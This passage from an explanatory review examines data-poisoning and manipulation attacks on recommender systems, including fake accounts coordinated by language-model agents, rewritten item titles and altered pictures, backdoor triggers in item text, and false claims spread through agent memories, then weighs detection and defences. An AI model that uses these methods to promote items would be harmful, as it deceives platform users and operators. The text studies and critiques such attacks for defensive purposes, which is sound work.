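$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} g(\hat r_{ui} - \hat r_{ut}), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

$\Gamma_u$ is user $u$'s current list, and $\hat r_{ui}$ and $\hat r_{ut}$ are the predicted ratings of a listed item and the target. With $b = 0.01$, $g$ is close to 1 when the listed item has the higher predicted rating and close to 0 when the target does. The sum therefore roughly counts the listed items that still rank above the target.

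They also used influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates how removing one training example would change a trained model, without retraining it. They picked the 400 real users whose ratings most affected the predictions for the target and designed the fake profiles with only those users in mind. The table shows the average hit ratio in top-10 lists for ten randomly chosen targets, with the number of fake users equal to 0.5% of the number of real ones.

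| Attack | Amazon music | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2016 attack, random filler items | 9.5% | 16.2% |
| 2016 attack, imitating real users | 10.2% | 17.6% |
| List objective, all users | 13.6% | 23.0% |
| List objective, 400 random users | 9.4% | 16.5% |
| List objective, 400 influential users | 15.2% | 22.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the new objective. Choosing influential users added 1.6 percentage points on the music data and nothing on Yelp. About 58 fake accounts put an item into the lists of roughly 2,600 of Yelp's 11,534 users. The attacker in this test knew all the data and the exact model.

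### Attacks on neural recommenders

Neural recommenders posed new problems for attackers because their inputs are user and item IDs, which an attacker cannot adjust by small amounts, and because they take much longer to retrain. Huang and colleagues trained a copy of the recommender with an extra loss term that favours recommending the target item, so that the copy resembles the model a successful attack would produce. They then chose filler items that the copy predicted a fake user would like.

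They tested the attack on NeuMF, the neural method from the earlier comparison of retention and plasticity. The table gives top-10 hit ratios for randomly chosen targets when the number of fake users is 5% of the number of real users.

| | MovieLens-100K | Last.fm | MovieLens-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 943 | 701 | 6,040 |
| Fake users | 47 | 35 | 302 |
| No attack | 0.25% | 0.24% | 0.17% |
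| Random profiles | 0.78% | 2.16% | 0.69% |
| Bandwagon profiles | 0.81% | 1.76% | 0.80% |
| 2016 attack | 0.90% | 2.10% | 0.60% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 1.51% | 2.43% | 0.99% |

The optimised attack performed best each time, but on Last.fm it was only slightly better than choosing filler items at random. Its advantage was much greater for unpopular target items. On MovieLens-100K, it raised their hit ratio from zero to 2.06%, compared with 0.33% for the best older method.

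These effects are small in absolute numbers. On MovieLens-1M, 302 fake accounts increased the number of real users who saw the target item from about 10 to about 60, or about one extra user for every six fake accounts.

These results differ sharply from those of Fang and colleagues. With 5% fake users, the 2016 attack reached a hit ratio of 57% on Amazon music with matrix factorisation, but only 0.9% on MovieLens-100K with NeuMF. The two tests used different models, different types of data (ratings in one and a record of who rated what in the other) and different amounts of real data per item, with about 6 ratings for the average music item and about 60 for the average film. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences, although the formula for matrix factorisation suggests that the number of ratings per item matters a lot. The percentage of fake users alone therefore predicts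 very little about an attack's effect.

Huang and colleagues' attack did not weaken much when the attacker knew less. With only 30% of the ratings, it reached 0.92% on MovieLens-1M instead of 0.99%. On MovieLens-100K, fake profiles designed for a network with the wrong number of layers did almost as well as those designed for the right number.

Zhang and colleagues went further by assuming an attacker who doesn't know what kind of recommender the site uses. Their system, LOKI, trains an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries sequences of actions and learns from a reward. The agent practises on several different recommenders that the attacker has trained. LOKI uses influence functions to estimate how much each fake sequence would help the attack, so these recommenders don't need constant retraining. An attack that works in simulation may still fail on the site if the site's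 recommender ranks items very differently from all the practice models.

### IndirectAD and the claim of 0.05%

Mao and colleagues claim that poisoning can have a noticeable effect when the attacker controls 0.05% of users. They argue that people dismiss poisoning as impractical because earlier attacks needed at least 1%. The earlier requirement was somewhat lower than that, since Fang and colleagues' attack had a clear effect at 0.5%, and at 0.3% it raised the hit ratio on Yelp from 0.15% to 6.4%. In those tests, however, the attacker had full knowledge, while Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who has part of the data and does not know the model.

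The IndirectAD attack promotes a target item by way of a second item, the trigger. For example, an attacker may want to push a motorbike video to people who watch baking videos. The model gives motorbike videos very low scores for these viewers, so promoting the video directly would take many fake profiles. A cake video is much easier to promote to them, so it can serve as the trigger. The fake users watch both videos, and the rest of their behaviour favours both. As the cake video rises in the baking viewers' recommendations, the motorbike video rises too, because the fake users' behaviour has linked the two. To choose the trigger, the attacker tests a first step of promotion on a substitute model and picks the item that responds best.

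Mao and colleagues compare IndirectAD with a 2020 attack that promotes the target item directly. The table shows the share of targeted users who had that item in their top 20 recommendations, for matrix factorisation and an attack size of 0.05%.

| Data | Real users | Fake users | No attack | Direct attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 21,965 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 19,008 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
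| Steam games | 31,971 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 1 | 5.82% | 5.36% | 6.20% |

With so few fake accounts, chance strongly affects the outcome. All the percentages for books in this comparison are whole multiples of 1/1,050, so IndirectAD probably placed the book in 4 of 1,050 lists with five fake users and in 12 with ten. On MovieLens-1M, the single fake user appears to add 0.38 points, which is less than the random variation. The paper's two values for the model without any attack, 5.36% and 5.82%, differ by 0.46 points.

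The paper also repeats the books experiment with randomly chosen target users and reports how much the results vary. At 0.05%, IndirectAD had a hit ratio of 0.19% with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the direct attack had 0.15% with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the two are hard to tell apart. Elsewhere, the paper reports 0.012% for IndirectAD and zero for the direct attack in what seems to be the same setting. At 0.1%, IndirectAD has a clear advantage, with 0.74% against 0.31% for the direct attack. On the books data, the evidence that a trigger helps is therefore reasonable for about ten fake users but weak for five.

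IndirectAD moved its target book near the top of the list for a few susceptible users but had little effect on everyone else. In tests on a group of users with similar tastes, the book reached the top 20 for about 1% of them, but its average position was around 19,650 out of 20,679.

### Fake users run by language models

The attacks described so far require the attacker to train models, sometimes for hours. Several research groups have recently used language models instead, which can produce a plausible history for a fake user without special training. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems from earlier that year. AgentSA assigns a language-model agent to each fake account, and AgentAttack uses a language model to select from profiles that older methods generated.

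Nguyen and colleagues' own system, AGAS, runs the fake accounts as a group. One agent coordinates the others over up to 18 rounds. After each round, it checks how the target's rank has changed in the fake accounts' recommendations and decides which accounts should promote the target and which should behave like ordinary users. Unlike a fixed set of profiles, the attack can therefore adapt when it isn't working. They report that a run takes about 24 minutes.

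In the main comparison, AGAS was 2.4 to 3 times as effective as the best earlier method on each of ten pairings of a dataset with a factorisation or neural model. For unpopular films in MovieLens-100K, for example, AGAS raised the hit ratio in a matrix-factorisation model's top-10 lists from 0.18% to 4.0%, while AgentAttack raised it to 1.36%.

A second comparison in the same paper gives AGAS a much smaller advantage. It runs AGAS, AgentSA and AgentAttack on six language models, and AGAS leads the better of its two rivals by 17% to 20%. With Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, AGAS reached 4.15% and AgentAttack 3.52%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy or state how many fake users the main comparison used. AGAS leads in both comparisons, but the threefold lead in the main one needs confirmation.

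The second comparison also shows that the attack works better with a better language model. AGAS reached 2.2% with Gemma 2 2B (a model small enough to run on a laptop), 3.7% with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and 4.15% with Claude Opus 4.5. The gains shrink as the models improve, so a still better model might add little to this attack. An attacker also doesn't need a company's best model to get most of the effect.

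### Why accuracy hardly moves

An operator who watches only overall accuracy may not notice any of this. When the target enters a top-10 list, it displaces one item, the one that was in tenth place. Overall HR@10 falls only if that tenth item was the one the user would have chosen. If the target enters a share $h$ of lists, and the item in place $K$ is the right one with probability $c_K$, then

$$\text{loss in HR@}K \approx h \times c_K$$

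If a recommender has an HR@10 of 20% and the tenth place contributes one percentage point of that, an attack that replaces the tenth item with its target in 5% of lists lowers HR@10 to 19.95%. That change is too small to distinguish from daily variation. Even if the attack put the target in every list, HR@10 would still be 19%.

Metrics that depend on position are more sensitive. If the target enters at the top of a list, every other item moves down one place, so the reciprocal rank of a correct item that was first falls from 1 to 0.5. But the average changes little if only a few percent of lists contain the target.

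Studies of these attacks don't often measure both the target item's hit ratio and the recommender's accuracy for real users. Fang et al., Huang et al. and Mao et al. all judge their attacks by the target's hit ratio, and Mao et al. report nothing about accuracy for real users. Nguyen et al. do measure accuracy, by checking how often the item a real user chose next appears in the recommendation list. Across three types of recommender, accuracy stayed closer to its level without an attack under AGAS than under the other attacks.

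Their comparison of language models gives a reason not to assume that every promotion attack leaves accuracy unchanged. When Claude Opus 4.5 ran the fake users, the right item appeared in 9.5% of real users' top-50 lists, compared with 5.1% when Gemma 2 2B ran them. Displacement cannot explain this gap, because the average place in those lists accounts for less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The less convincing fake profiles may have distorted the vectors of many items, or something else in the experiment may have changed. The comparison doesn't include accuracy without an attack, so it can't show how much damage each version did.

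Untargeted damage is harder because the attacker can't concentrate on one item. In the Yelp experiment, 58 fake users gave the target item 58 ratings, while the average item had about 20. Including ratings of filler items, they added roughly 1,200 ratings, or 0.24% of the log. That is enough to change one item's vector but very little when spread over 25,229 items. This fits Betello's finding that fake users changed real users' lists much more than their accuracy. Betello's fake users followed simple rules and were not designed to do harm, so a purpose-built untargeted attack could do more.

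### What small datasets can show

The following table puts four of the results on a common scale. Each list has $K$ places for a catalogue of $N$ items, so the average item's hit ratio is $K/N$.

| Attack | Data | Fake users | Target's hit ratio | Average item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Yelp | 58 | 22.6% | 0.04% |
| Huang and colleagues | MovieLens-1M | 302 | 0.99% | 0.27% |
| Mao and colleagues | Amazon books | 5 | 0.38% | 0.10% |
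| Nguyen and colleagues | MovieLens-100K | Not stated | 4.0% | 0.59% |

Apart from the Yelp result, the attacks made the target about four to seven times as visible as an average item. That could be worth money to a seller whose product was previously invisible, but it is far from giving the seller control over the recommender.

All of these datasets are tiny by industrial standards. The largest that Mao and colleagues used has about 32,000 users, while Kuaishou has 400 million. For an obscure item and a small audience, though, an attacker may need about as many accounts on a large platform as on a small one, because the total number of users doesn't appear in the cosine calculation. Twenty fake views link a video with 10 viewers to one with 100 on a site of any size. Scaling up by percentage, so that an attack at 0.05% would need 200,000 accounts on Kuaishou, is therefore probably wrong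 in such cases.

An attacker needs more accounts to reach a fixed share of a large platform's users, because they would have to link the target to very popular items or to many less popular ones. A large catalogue also contains more genuine items competing for each place in a list. Percentages understate the threat to niche audiences and may overstate what an attacker could do to everyone's recommendations.

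Public datasets may also make attacks look easier than they are. The average book in Mao and colleagues' data has only about eight interactions, so five fake ones are a substantial addition. The average film in their version of MovieLens-1M has more than 230, and the effect of the smallest attack there could not be distinguished from random variation. An item that has been on sale for a while on a working platform would often have a number of interactions closer to the film's than to the book's.

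The recommenders in these experiments are also simulated. The researchers trained each one on a public log, usually as a single model that produced the final list. A working site adds retrieval, re-ranking and business rules, any of which could drop the target, and it may discard suspicious accounts before training. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not directly measure performance on an industrial platform, where an attacker would face the cost of creating accounts and several kinds of fraud detection. They also warn that the attack may transfer poorly if the attacker has to use data from an unrelated site.

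Under the hit ratio, an attack succeeds once the target item enters a recommendation list, whether or not anyone clicks on it. On a real site, users' clicks could keep the item in the lists after the fake accounts are gone, but if users kept scrolling past it, the next model trained on their behaviour would rank it lower.

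## Manipulated item content and recommenders built on language models

Fake profiles influence a recommender through clicks and ratings. Many recommenders also use an item's title or picture, which the seller supplies and can change without any fake accounts. Operators use this content anyway because it helps with cold start, when an item has few or no clicks or ratings.

### Small changes to pictures

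A visually aware recommender adds a term for the item's picture to the usual dot product:

$$s(u,i) = p_u \cdot q_i + v_u \cdot f(x_i)$$

Here $p_u$ and $q_i$ are the vectors trained on clicks, $f(x_i)$ is a list of features that a neural network extracts from picture $x_i$, and $v_u$ describes how user $u$ responds to those features. A new item's click vector is barely trained, so the item's score comes mostly from its picture. Suppose the thumbnail of a new motorbike video has features (0.2, 0.7) and Ben's $v_u$ is (0.8, 0.1). The picture then contributes 0.23 to the score. If the seller alters the thumbnail so that its features become (0.6, 0.5), the contribution rises to 0.53.

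A person may see no difference between an item's original thumbnail and a manipulated one. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and changes too small to notice in each of them can add up to a large change in the picture's features. Liu and Larson developed two attacks that use this effect in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, which circulated in 2020 and appeared at a conference in 2021. One raises the item's predicted score across all users, and the other moves the picture's features towards those of an item the recommender already shows often. Both are still standard comparisons in newer research, including *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026).

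### Three designs and their inputs

Language models have given item text more influence over recommendations. In some systems, a language model only turns item descriptions into vectors for a conventional recommender. In others, it produces the recommendations itself. Three designs of this second kind differ in what an outsider can influence.

A prompt-based recommender gives the language model an instruction and the user's recent items as text, often with candidates to rank. A generative recommender represents each item by a short code, such as 193, 239, 110, similar to the content-based IDs that Meta uses for ads. The model generates the next item's code one number at a time, and the system looks up the matching item. An agent with memory keeps a written description of the user's tastes, which a language model revises after each interaction.

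| Design | What an outsider can influence | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based recommender | Item titles and descriptions; logged histories, if the operator fine-tunes the model on them | In use, once the new text is in the prompt, or after fine-tuning |
| Generative recommender | Logged histories, and possibly the content from which the system derives item codes | After retraining |
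| Agent with memory | Descriptions and interactions that the agent takes into its memory | In use, with no retraining |

### Rewritten titles

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys several kinds of text attack. In one, the attacker exploits cognitive biases by adding sentences to an item's description, such as claims about its popularity. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in item texts during training, and the model later recommends items containing that trigger regardless of the user's tastes. The survey also cites evidence that recommenders built on language models tend to favour AI-generated content, so a seller who uses a chatbot to tidy up a description might gain exposure without intending any manipulation.

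Many earlier attacks on these systems assumed that the attacker could see the operator's prompt or the model. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its attacker sees a fifth of the interactions and can send the recommender a limited number of queries. The attacker uses these to estimate the hidden prompt and to train a small substitute model for planning the attack. The attack, called PUDA, rewrites the titles of five of the least popular items, keeping them close in meaning to the originals, and adds fake users equal in number to 2% of the real ones.

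The researchers also tested four older ways of altering titles, with and without randomly generated fake users. The table gives the target items' hit ratios in top-50 lists after the operator fine-tunes the model. The last row gives an average item's hit ratio for comparison.

| | Beauty products | Steam games | Goodreads books |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.032% | 0.084% | 0% |
| Altered titles only, best older method | 0.032% | 0.127% | 0.066% |
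| Altered titles and random fake users, best older method | 0.045% | 0.147% | 0.056% |
| PUDA | 0.093% | 0.164% | 0.066% |
| Average item | 0.092% | 0.156% | 1.232% |

PUDA roughly tripled the targets' exposure on the beauty data, but only to the level of an average product. If the percentages are shares of users, the increase is from about 13 to 37 of the 40,226 users, and it took some 800 fake accounts. On Goodreads, altering titles without any fake users worked equally well, but the books remained far less visible than average. For the top 10 on the beauty data, Zhao and colleagues report an NDCG of 0.0408% and a hit ratio of 0.0405%. Under the usual definitions, NDCG cannot exceed the hit ratio, so tiny differences in these results deserve little weight.

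The rows where only titles were altered come closest here to testing what a seller can do without fake accounts. The gains are small and unreliable. One method that replaces words with synonyms lowered the beauty products' hit ratio in top-10 lists from 0.0105% to 0.0079%.

### Text and pictures together

VENOMREC attacks recommenders that use both text and images. In such a model, an honest description can offset a doctored photograph, so VENOMREC alters text and image together, moving both towards the typical content of bestsellers in the same category. Compromised users add the altered content to the training data through reviews and images, and it takes effect when the operator fine-tunes the model.

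With 0.1% of users compromised, the target item reached the top 20 recommendations for an average of 73% of other users across three Amazon datasets. The best competing attack in each test averaged 21%. On the clothing data, 0.1% is about 39 accounts. There, the target's hit ratio rose from zero to 71.7% in the top 20, but only to 11.6% in the top five. Nearly two thirds of its appearances were in places 11 to 20, which many shoppers never reach.

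The fake accounts contributed a good part of the effect. The target item still reached 26.7% of top-20 lists when Guan and colleagues left its content unchanged and only planted histories that placed it beside popular items. Altering pictures raised this to 41.7%, and separately altering text raised it to 56.2%. Coordinating the text and picture added the last 15.5 percentage points. VENOMREC therefore combines fake behaviour with fake content, and its results do not show that content alone could have the same effect.

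The results also show that an honest description protected against altered pictures much less for toys than for clothing. With the same share of compromised users, one of Liu and Larson's attacks, which changes only the picture, reached 32.0% of top-20 lists for toys but 12.5% for clothing.

Another reason for caution is that VENOMREC adjusts numerical features that a network has extracted from an image, while a real attacker can only upload an image and would have to find one that produces those features. Even so, none of the three defences the researchers tested brought the target's hit ratio for clothing below 63%, and a filter that looks for unusual user histories had almost no effect.

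### Promotion through item codes

Once a generative recommender has converted every item into a code, it makes recommendations without using item descriptions. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) therefore attacks the interaction histories from which the model learns which code follows which, and leaves item content unchanged. The attack links a target item to a popular trigger item. After retraining, the model recommends the target to people whose latest interaction was with the trigger.

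In one example, the trigger is a digital caliper and the target is a metal hose clamp. For a user who had just looked at the caliper, the attack moved the clamp from outside the model's top 50 recommendations to first place.

Making the target more common had almost no effect by itself. When fake histories of random items ended with the target and made up 1% of the training histories, its top-10 hit ratio rose by 0.1 percentage points on a dataset of industrial products. Placing the trigger just before the target raised the gain to 43.3 points. AlignPoison improves on this by choosing what comes before the trigger. It queries the recommender to find common contexts after which the model already tends to recommend the trigger. The table compares its gains, in percentage points, with those of the best of four other methods that use the same trigger.

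| Data | Best other method, 0.5% fake histories | AlignPoison, 0.5% | Best other method, 1% | AlignPoison, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 22.7 | 36.7 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

Choosing context carefully helps most when the attacker has few fake histories. Doubling the number of fake histories almost eliminated this advantage on office products, and brought no further gain for any method on short videos.

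These figures look much larger than those for ordinary promotion attacks because they count only people who have just interacted with the trigger. If 2% of visits follow such an interaction, a gain of 36.7 points adds the target to about 0.7% of all lists. That can still be valuable to a seller of hose clamps, since the people who see the target have just shown interest in a related product.

AlignPoison exploits the same weakness as the twenty fake viewers who linked two videos in the earlier cosine example. Replacing item vectors with codes does not remove this weakness, because the model still learns from sequences of user actions. Item codes do block one route of attack, because editing an item's description has no effect until the system computes a new code. The experiments don't test whether a seller could choose content that gets a favourable code from the start.

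The attacker also needs to submit arbitrary histories to the recommender and read its answers. Limited to 100 queries, the attack had nearly its full effect on short videos. If a shop offered no such interface, the attacker would have to build up those histories in real accounts, which is slower and easier to notice.

### Claims that spread through memory

An attack on an agent with memory can work even when the language model stays frozen. Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Virus Cascade*, study systems in which both users and items have written memories. When a user watches a video, the language model updates the user's and the video's memories, using each to revise the other. The next viewer's agent then reads the video's revised memory. These updates let the system apply what it learns from one user to another, but they can also carry false claims between users who have no direct contact.

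To test how far a claim spreads, the researchers wrote four rare phrases into the memory of an artificial user and let that user take part in one round of interactions. They then removed it and ran four more rounds with 100 ordinary users. By the end, at least one of the phrases had appeared in the memories of 38% of the ordinary users, compared with 2% in a run without the artificial user. The model rewrote each user's memory every round, but a phrase that had entered a memory was still there about 80% of the time in later rounds.

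The planted claim spread less to users further from the artificial user. Among users who shared an item with the artificial user, 33.6% ended up with a memory that agreed with the claim, compared with 25.8% one step further away and 6.7% beyond that. The share was zero at every distance when the artificial user had the same interactions but no claim to pass on, so the claim itself caused the spread. The experiment wrote the claim directly into a memory, which a real attacker could not do, so it measures how a claim spreads once it is in a memory.

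The attack, VirusCascade, uses only what a seller could access from outside the system. It rewrites the target's description around qualities that buyers of popular items value, and adds fake users equal to 5% of the real ones, whose interactions lead from popular items to the target. The table shows the target's hit ratio among real users for three systems that give the language model different amounts of evidence. The last row gives the hit ratio expected if each user's 100 candidates were ordered at random.

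| What the model reads when ranking | Music, top 10 | Music, top 20 | Film and TV, top 10 | Film and TV, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent user memory and item memories | 11.1% | 37.4% | 7.0% | 24.0% |
| Also the memories of past items | 13.1% | 46.5% | 9.0% | 30.0% |
| Also retrieved older preferences | 18.2% | 54.5% | 11.3% | 38.0% |
| Random order | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

VirusCascade's average hit ratio for the top 20 is 38.4%, almost twice the 19.9% average of the best competing attack in each test. For the top 10, its average is 11.6%, little better than a random order would give. The main comparison doesn't give the target's hit ratio without an attack, but under most other attacks on the music systems, the target reached fewer than 10% of top-20 lists. The targets were obscure items that the systems normally ranked low, so VirusCascade did make a difference, mostly by lifting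 them into the middle of the candidate list. With only about 100 test users, a gap of ten percentage points represents about ten people.

The attack was much weaker with only the rewritten description or only the planned fake interactions. In the simplest music system, the full attack put the target item in 37.4% of top-20 lists, compared with 13.1% when the fake interactions were random and 7.1% when the description was unchanged. DrunkAgent, an older attack, uses text in the description to disrupt how agents update their memories. It reached 38.0% in the music system that retrieves older preferences, but 3% or less in the other two music systems.

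Hao and colleagues report that the effect of VirusCascade faded over 20 rounds with no further fake activity, and that five fake accounts had less effect among 500 users than among 100.

Readers found the rewritten descriptions hard to tell from genuine ones, even though only about a third of the original wording remained. Twenty participants flagged 21.9% of the rewritten descriptions as manipulated, compared with 19.3% of the originals. A moderator would have trouble objecting to a fluent, factually consistent description that stresses what buyers care about, since sellers often write such descriptions. This makes the rewriting harder to call an attack than the fake interactions are.

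### How close these systems are to real ones

Some commercial recommenders use language models. Wang and colleagues name ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus. OneRec generates item codes, as does the model that AlignPoison attacks, so the AlignPoison study is the closest match to a deployed design. The two match only in architecture, because the study's experiments used public datasets and a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

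The systems in *Virus Cascade* are further from practice. The paper calls their design emerging and notes that many practical agents update only the user's memory and keep item profiles fixed, so a claim can spread by only one of the two routes. The tests also always include the target item among the candidates. On a site with a separate retrieval stage, an obscure item might never reach the language model, however persuasive its description. End-to-end generative recommenders lack this protection because they have no separate retrieval stage.

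None of the four 2026 studies tested a working platform, where sellers' edits may go through review. All four include fake or compromised users, although language-model agents can now write these users' profiles. The evidence that a seller can gain much by editing content alone is therefore weaker than the headline results suggest.

Average accuracy is a poor warning sign here, as it is for older recommenders. In the simplest music system, the top-20 hit ratio for items users actually chose was 25% under VirusCascade and 26% without it.

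The designs differ more in how an operator can undo the damage. If a misleading title affects a prompt-based recommender only at inference, restoring the old title ends the effect from the next request. If the model has learned from planted text or histories, the operator has to remove them and retrain. If agents share what they learn, removing the source may not be enough. In the memory experiment, the artificial user was gone after one round, but its phrases kept reaching new people.

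## Detecting fake accounts and limiting their influence

Before training, an operator can use a detector to find accounts that look fake and remove their data. During training, the operator can use a method that reduces the effect of any fake data that remain. Most of these methods have only experimental support, but a few also have a mathematical proof.

### Features of a single profile

Early detectors compute a few statistics for each account and flag unusual values. A common one is rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA), which measures how far a user's ratings are from the average, with more weight on items that few people have rated:

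$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i \in I_u} \frac{|r_{ui} - \bar r_i|}{c_i}$$

Here $I_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ has rated, $r_{ui}$ is the user's rating of item $i$, $\bar r_i$ is the item's average rating and $c_i$ is its number of ratings.

Suppose an obscure film has five ratings with an average of two stars, and a fake account gives it five. The average rises to 2.5, so the fake rating is 2.5 stars from the average. Dividing this by the film's six ratings gives about 0.42. The account also rates nine popular films with 1,000 ratings each, and is half a star from the average each time. Its rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) is the sum of each film's deviation divided by its number of ratings, averaged over the ten films, which comes to 0.042. A real user who rates ten such popular films and is a whole star from the average each time has an RDMA of 0.001.

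The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists other features, including the variance of a user's ratings, the number of ratings and the average similarity to the most similar users. Fake profiles typically have a high rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) and a low similarity to the users most like them.

RDMA works less well when the attacker uses many accounts. If 30 fake accounts give the motorbike film five stars, the film then has 35 ratings and its average rises to 4.6. Each fake account's RDMA falls to 0.0017, not far above the real user's, because the fake ratings have moved the average they are compared with. RDMA also depends on star ratings, and Huang and colleagues point out that it is always zero on a site that logs only clicks.

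### Accounts that act together

Other detectors look for groups. SVM-TIA, a widely used method, first uses a classifier to pick out suspicious accounts from their profile statistics. It then counts how many of these accounts gave each item the top rating. If an item's count passes a threshold, SVM-TIA treats that item as the target, flags the suspicious accounts that gave it the top rating, and clears the others.

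Clustering methods group accounts that behave similarly and look for unusually dense groups, since fake profiles generated by the same method tend to resemble one another. Graph methods use the links between accounts and items. In belief propagation, for example, an account's suspicion score rises if it has rated suspect items, and an item's score rises if suspect accounts have rated it. The detector repeats these updates until the scores settle. It can then flag a fake account with an ordinary-looking profile because it rated the same items as other fake accounts.

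But real people also act in groups. The ten thousand motorcycling readers who joined the video site in the earlier example would look like a dense cluster of new accounts around a few obscure videos.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector can flag mostly real users, because real users greatly outnumber fake ones. Suppose a site has a million accounts, and its detector catches 95% of the fake ones but wrongly flags 2% of the real ones.

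| Fake accounts | Fake accounts caught | Real accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5%) | 47,500 | 19,000 | 71% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 500 (0.05%) | 475 | 19,990 | 2% |

The last row uses the attack size that Mao and colleagues studied. At that size, half of the flagged accounts would be real even if the detector wrongly flagged only about one real user in 2,100.

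If the operator removes all the flagged accounts' data, the model loses the histories of about 20,000 real people. A stricter threshold would spare more of them but miss more fake accounts. The operator could also respond more mildly, for example by asking flagged users to confirm a phone number.

### How attackers imitate real users

Attackers can design their profiles to avoid detection. Some train a neural network to generate profiles that resemble those of real users. Huang and colleagues' 2021 attack on neural recommenders limits how often its fake users rate the same filler items, which makes these users harder to recognise as a group.

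The researchers tested this attack and three older ones against the SVM-TIA detector on MovieLens-100K, with 943 real users and 47 fake ones (5% of the number of real users). The last column gives the target's top-10 hit ratio after the detector removed the accounts it flagged. Without any attack or detector, the hit ratio was 0.25%.

| Attack | Fake users missed | Real users flagged | Target's hit ratio |
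|---|---|---|---|
| Random profiles | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.20% |
| Bandwagon profiles | 1.3% | 0.08% | 0.19% |
| 2016 attack | 3.0% | 0.50% | 0.31% |
| 2021 attack | 23.4% | 12.9% | 0.67% |

The detector was nearly perfect against the simplest profiles. Against the 2021 attack, it missed 11 of the 47 fake users and flagged about 122 real ones, so 77% of the flagged accounts were real. The target's hit ratio still rose to 0.67%, about 2.7 times its starting value, compared with 1.51% without a detector. Detection therefore prevented about two-thirds of the increase. The remaining increase equals roughly four extra users out of 943.

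The researchers trained a separate classifier for each attack, using 300 real users and 300 fake ones from that same attack. This made detection easier than it would be for an operator facing a new attack, who would have no such examples. However, the researchers had only ratings, while an operator can also use registration details and social links between accounts.

An attacker can make the target harder to identify by not requiring every fake user to rate it. When Huang and colleagues tried this with no detector in place, the hit ratio rose to 0.64%, compared with 1.51% when every fake user had to rate the target, so the attack lost more than half of its effect.

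### Detection with language models

Several recent detectors use language models, whose general knowledge may help them recognise attacks unlike those in the training data. Wang and colleagues describe three in their 2026 survey of trustworthy recommendation. LoRec uses a language model to assess how likely a user is to be a fraud, and reduces that user's influence on training accordingly. The other two check the text of items. P-Scanner uses a language model fine-tuned on poisoned titles generated by an AI agent. RewriteDetection splits an item's text into two parts and uses a language model to judge whether another model has maliciously altered the text.

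Text detectors also have a base-rate problem. Honest sellers use chatbots too, so signs that a chatbot rewrote a text are weak evidence of an attack.

### Giving suspects less weight

An operator can reduce a suspect's influence without removing the account. LoRec and an older method, GraphRfi, multiply each user's part of the training loss by the probability that the user is genuine:

$$L = \sum_u P(u \text{ is genuine}) \sum_i L(u,i)$$

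During training, GraphRfi estimates the probability that each user is genuine and scales the user's influence by it. A user with a probability of 0.9 keeps 90% of the usual influence, so misjudging a real user does less harm than deleting the account would. GraphRfi assumes that real people behave fairly predictably, so an account becomes suspect if its actions differ a lot from the recommender's predictions. A real user with unusual tastes could also look suspect.

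The base-rate problem also affects weighting. In the earlier example with 1% fake accounts, a flagged account has a 32% chance of being fake, so weighting it by its probability of being real would leave it 68% of its influence. With 0.05% fake accounts, a flagged account would keep 98%, and the defence would do almost nothing. A detector trained on equal numbers of real and fake users will overestimate the chance of fraud, so it will further reduce the influence of both fake accounts and the real users it wrongly flags.

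### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes no attempt to identify fake users. It trains the recommender to stay accurate when its parameters shift slightly in the most harmful direction. The best-known version, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), dates from 2018 and has the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L(D;\theta) + \lambda L(D;\theta + \Delta)$$

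Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, including the user and item vectors, $D$ is the log and $L$ is the ranking loss. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation $\Delta$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts $\theta$ to keep the loss low with and without that perturbation, and $\lambda$ balances the two losses. In practice, each training step uses the gradient to estimate the worst perturbation, adds it to the parameters and then updates the model.

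Perturbing vectors during training can help against fake accounts because, in matrix factorisation, those accounts affect real users only through vectors trained on everyone's data. If fake clicks move an item's vector by at most $\varepsilon$, a user's score for that item changes by at most $\varepsilon$ times the length of the user's vector. Ben's vector, (0.8, 0.1), has a length of 0.81, and his scores for bread and cake were 0.72 and 0.60. A shift of 0.15 in the cake vector could close this gap of 0.12. If adversarial training widened the gap to 0.30, the attacker would need a shift of 0.37.

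This protection covers only small shifts, but a few dozen fake accounts can move an obscure item's vector a long way. If the fake data are already in the log, the method also starts from vectors the attack has moved.

*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) argues that adversarial training can improve both robustness and accuracy when the training log contains fake users. Its theoretical analysis treats random differences between users as Gaussian noise. The paper's method, PamaCF, uses different perturbation sizes for different users.

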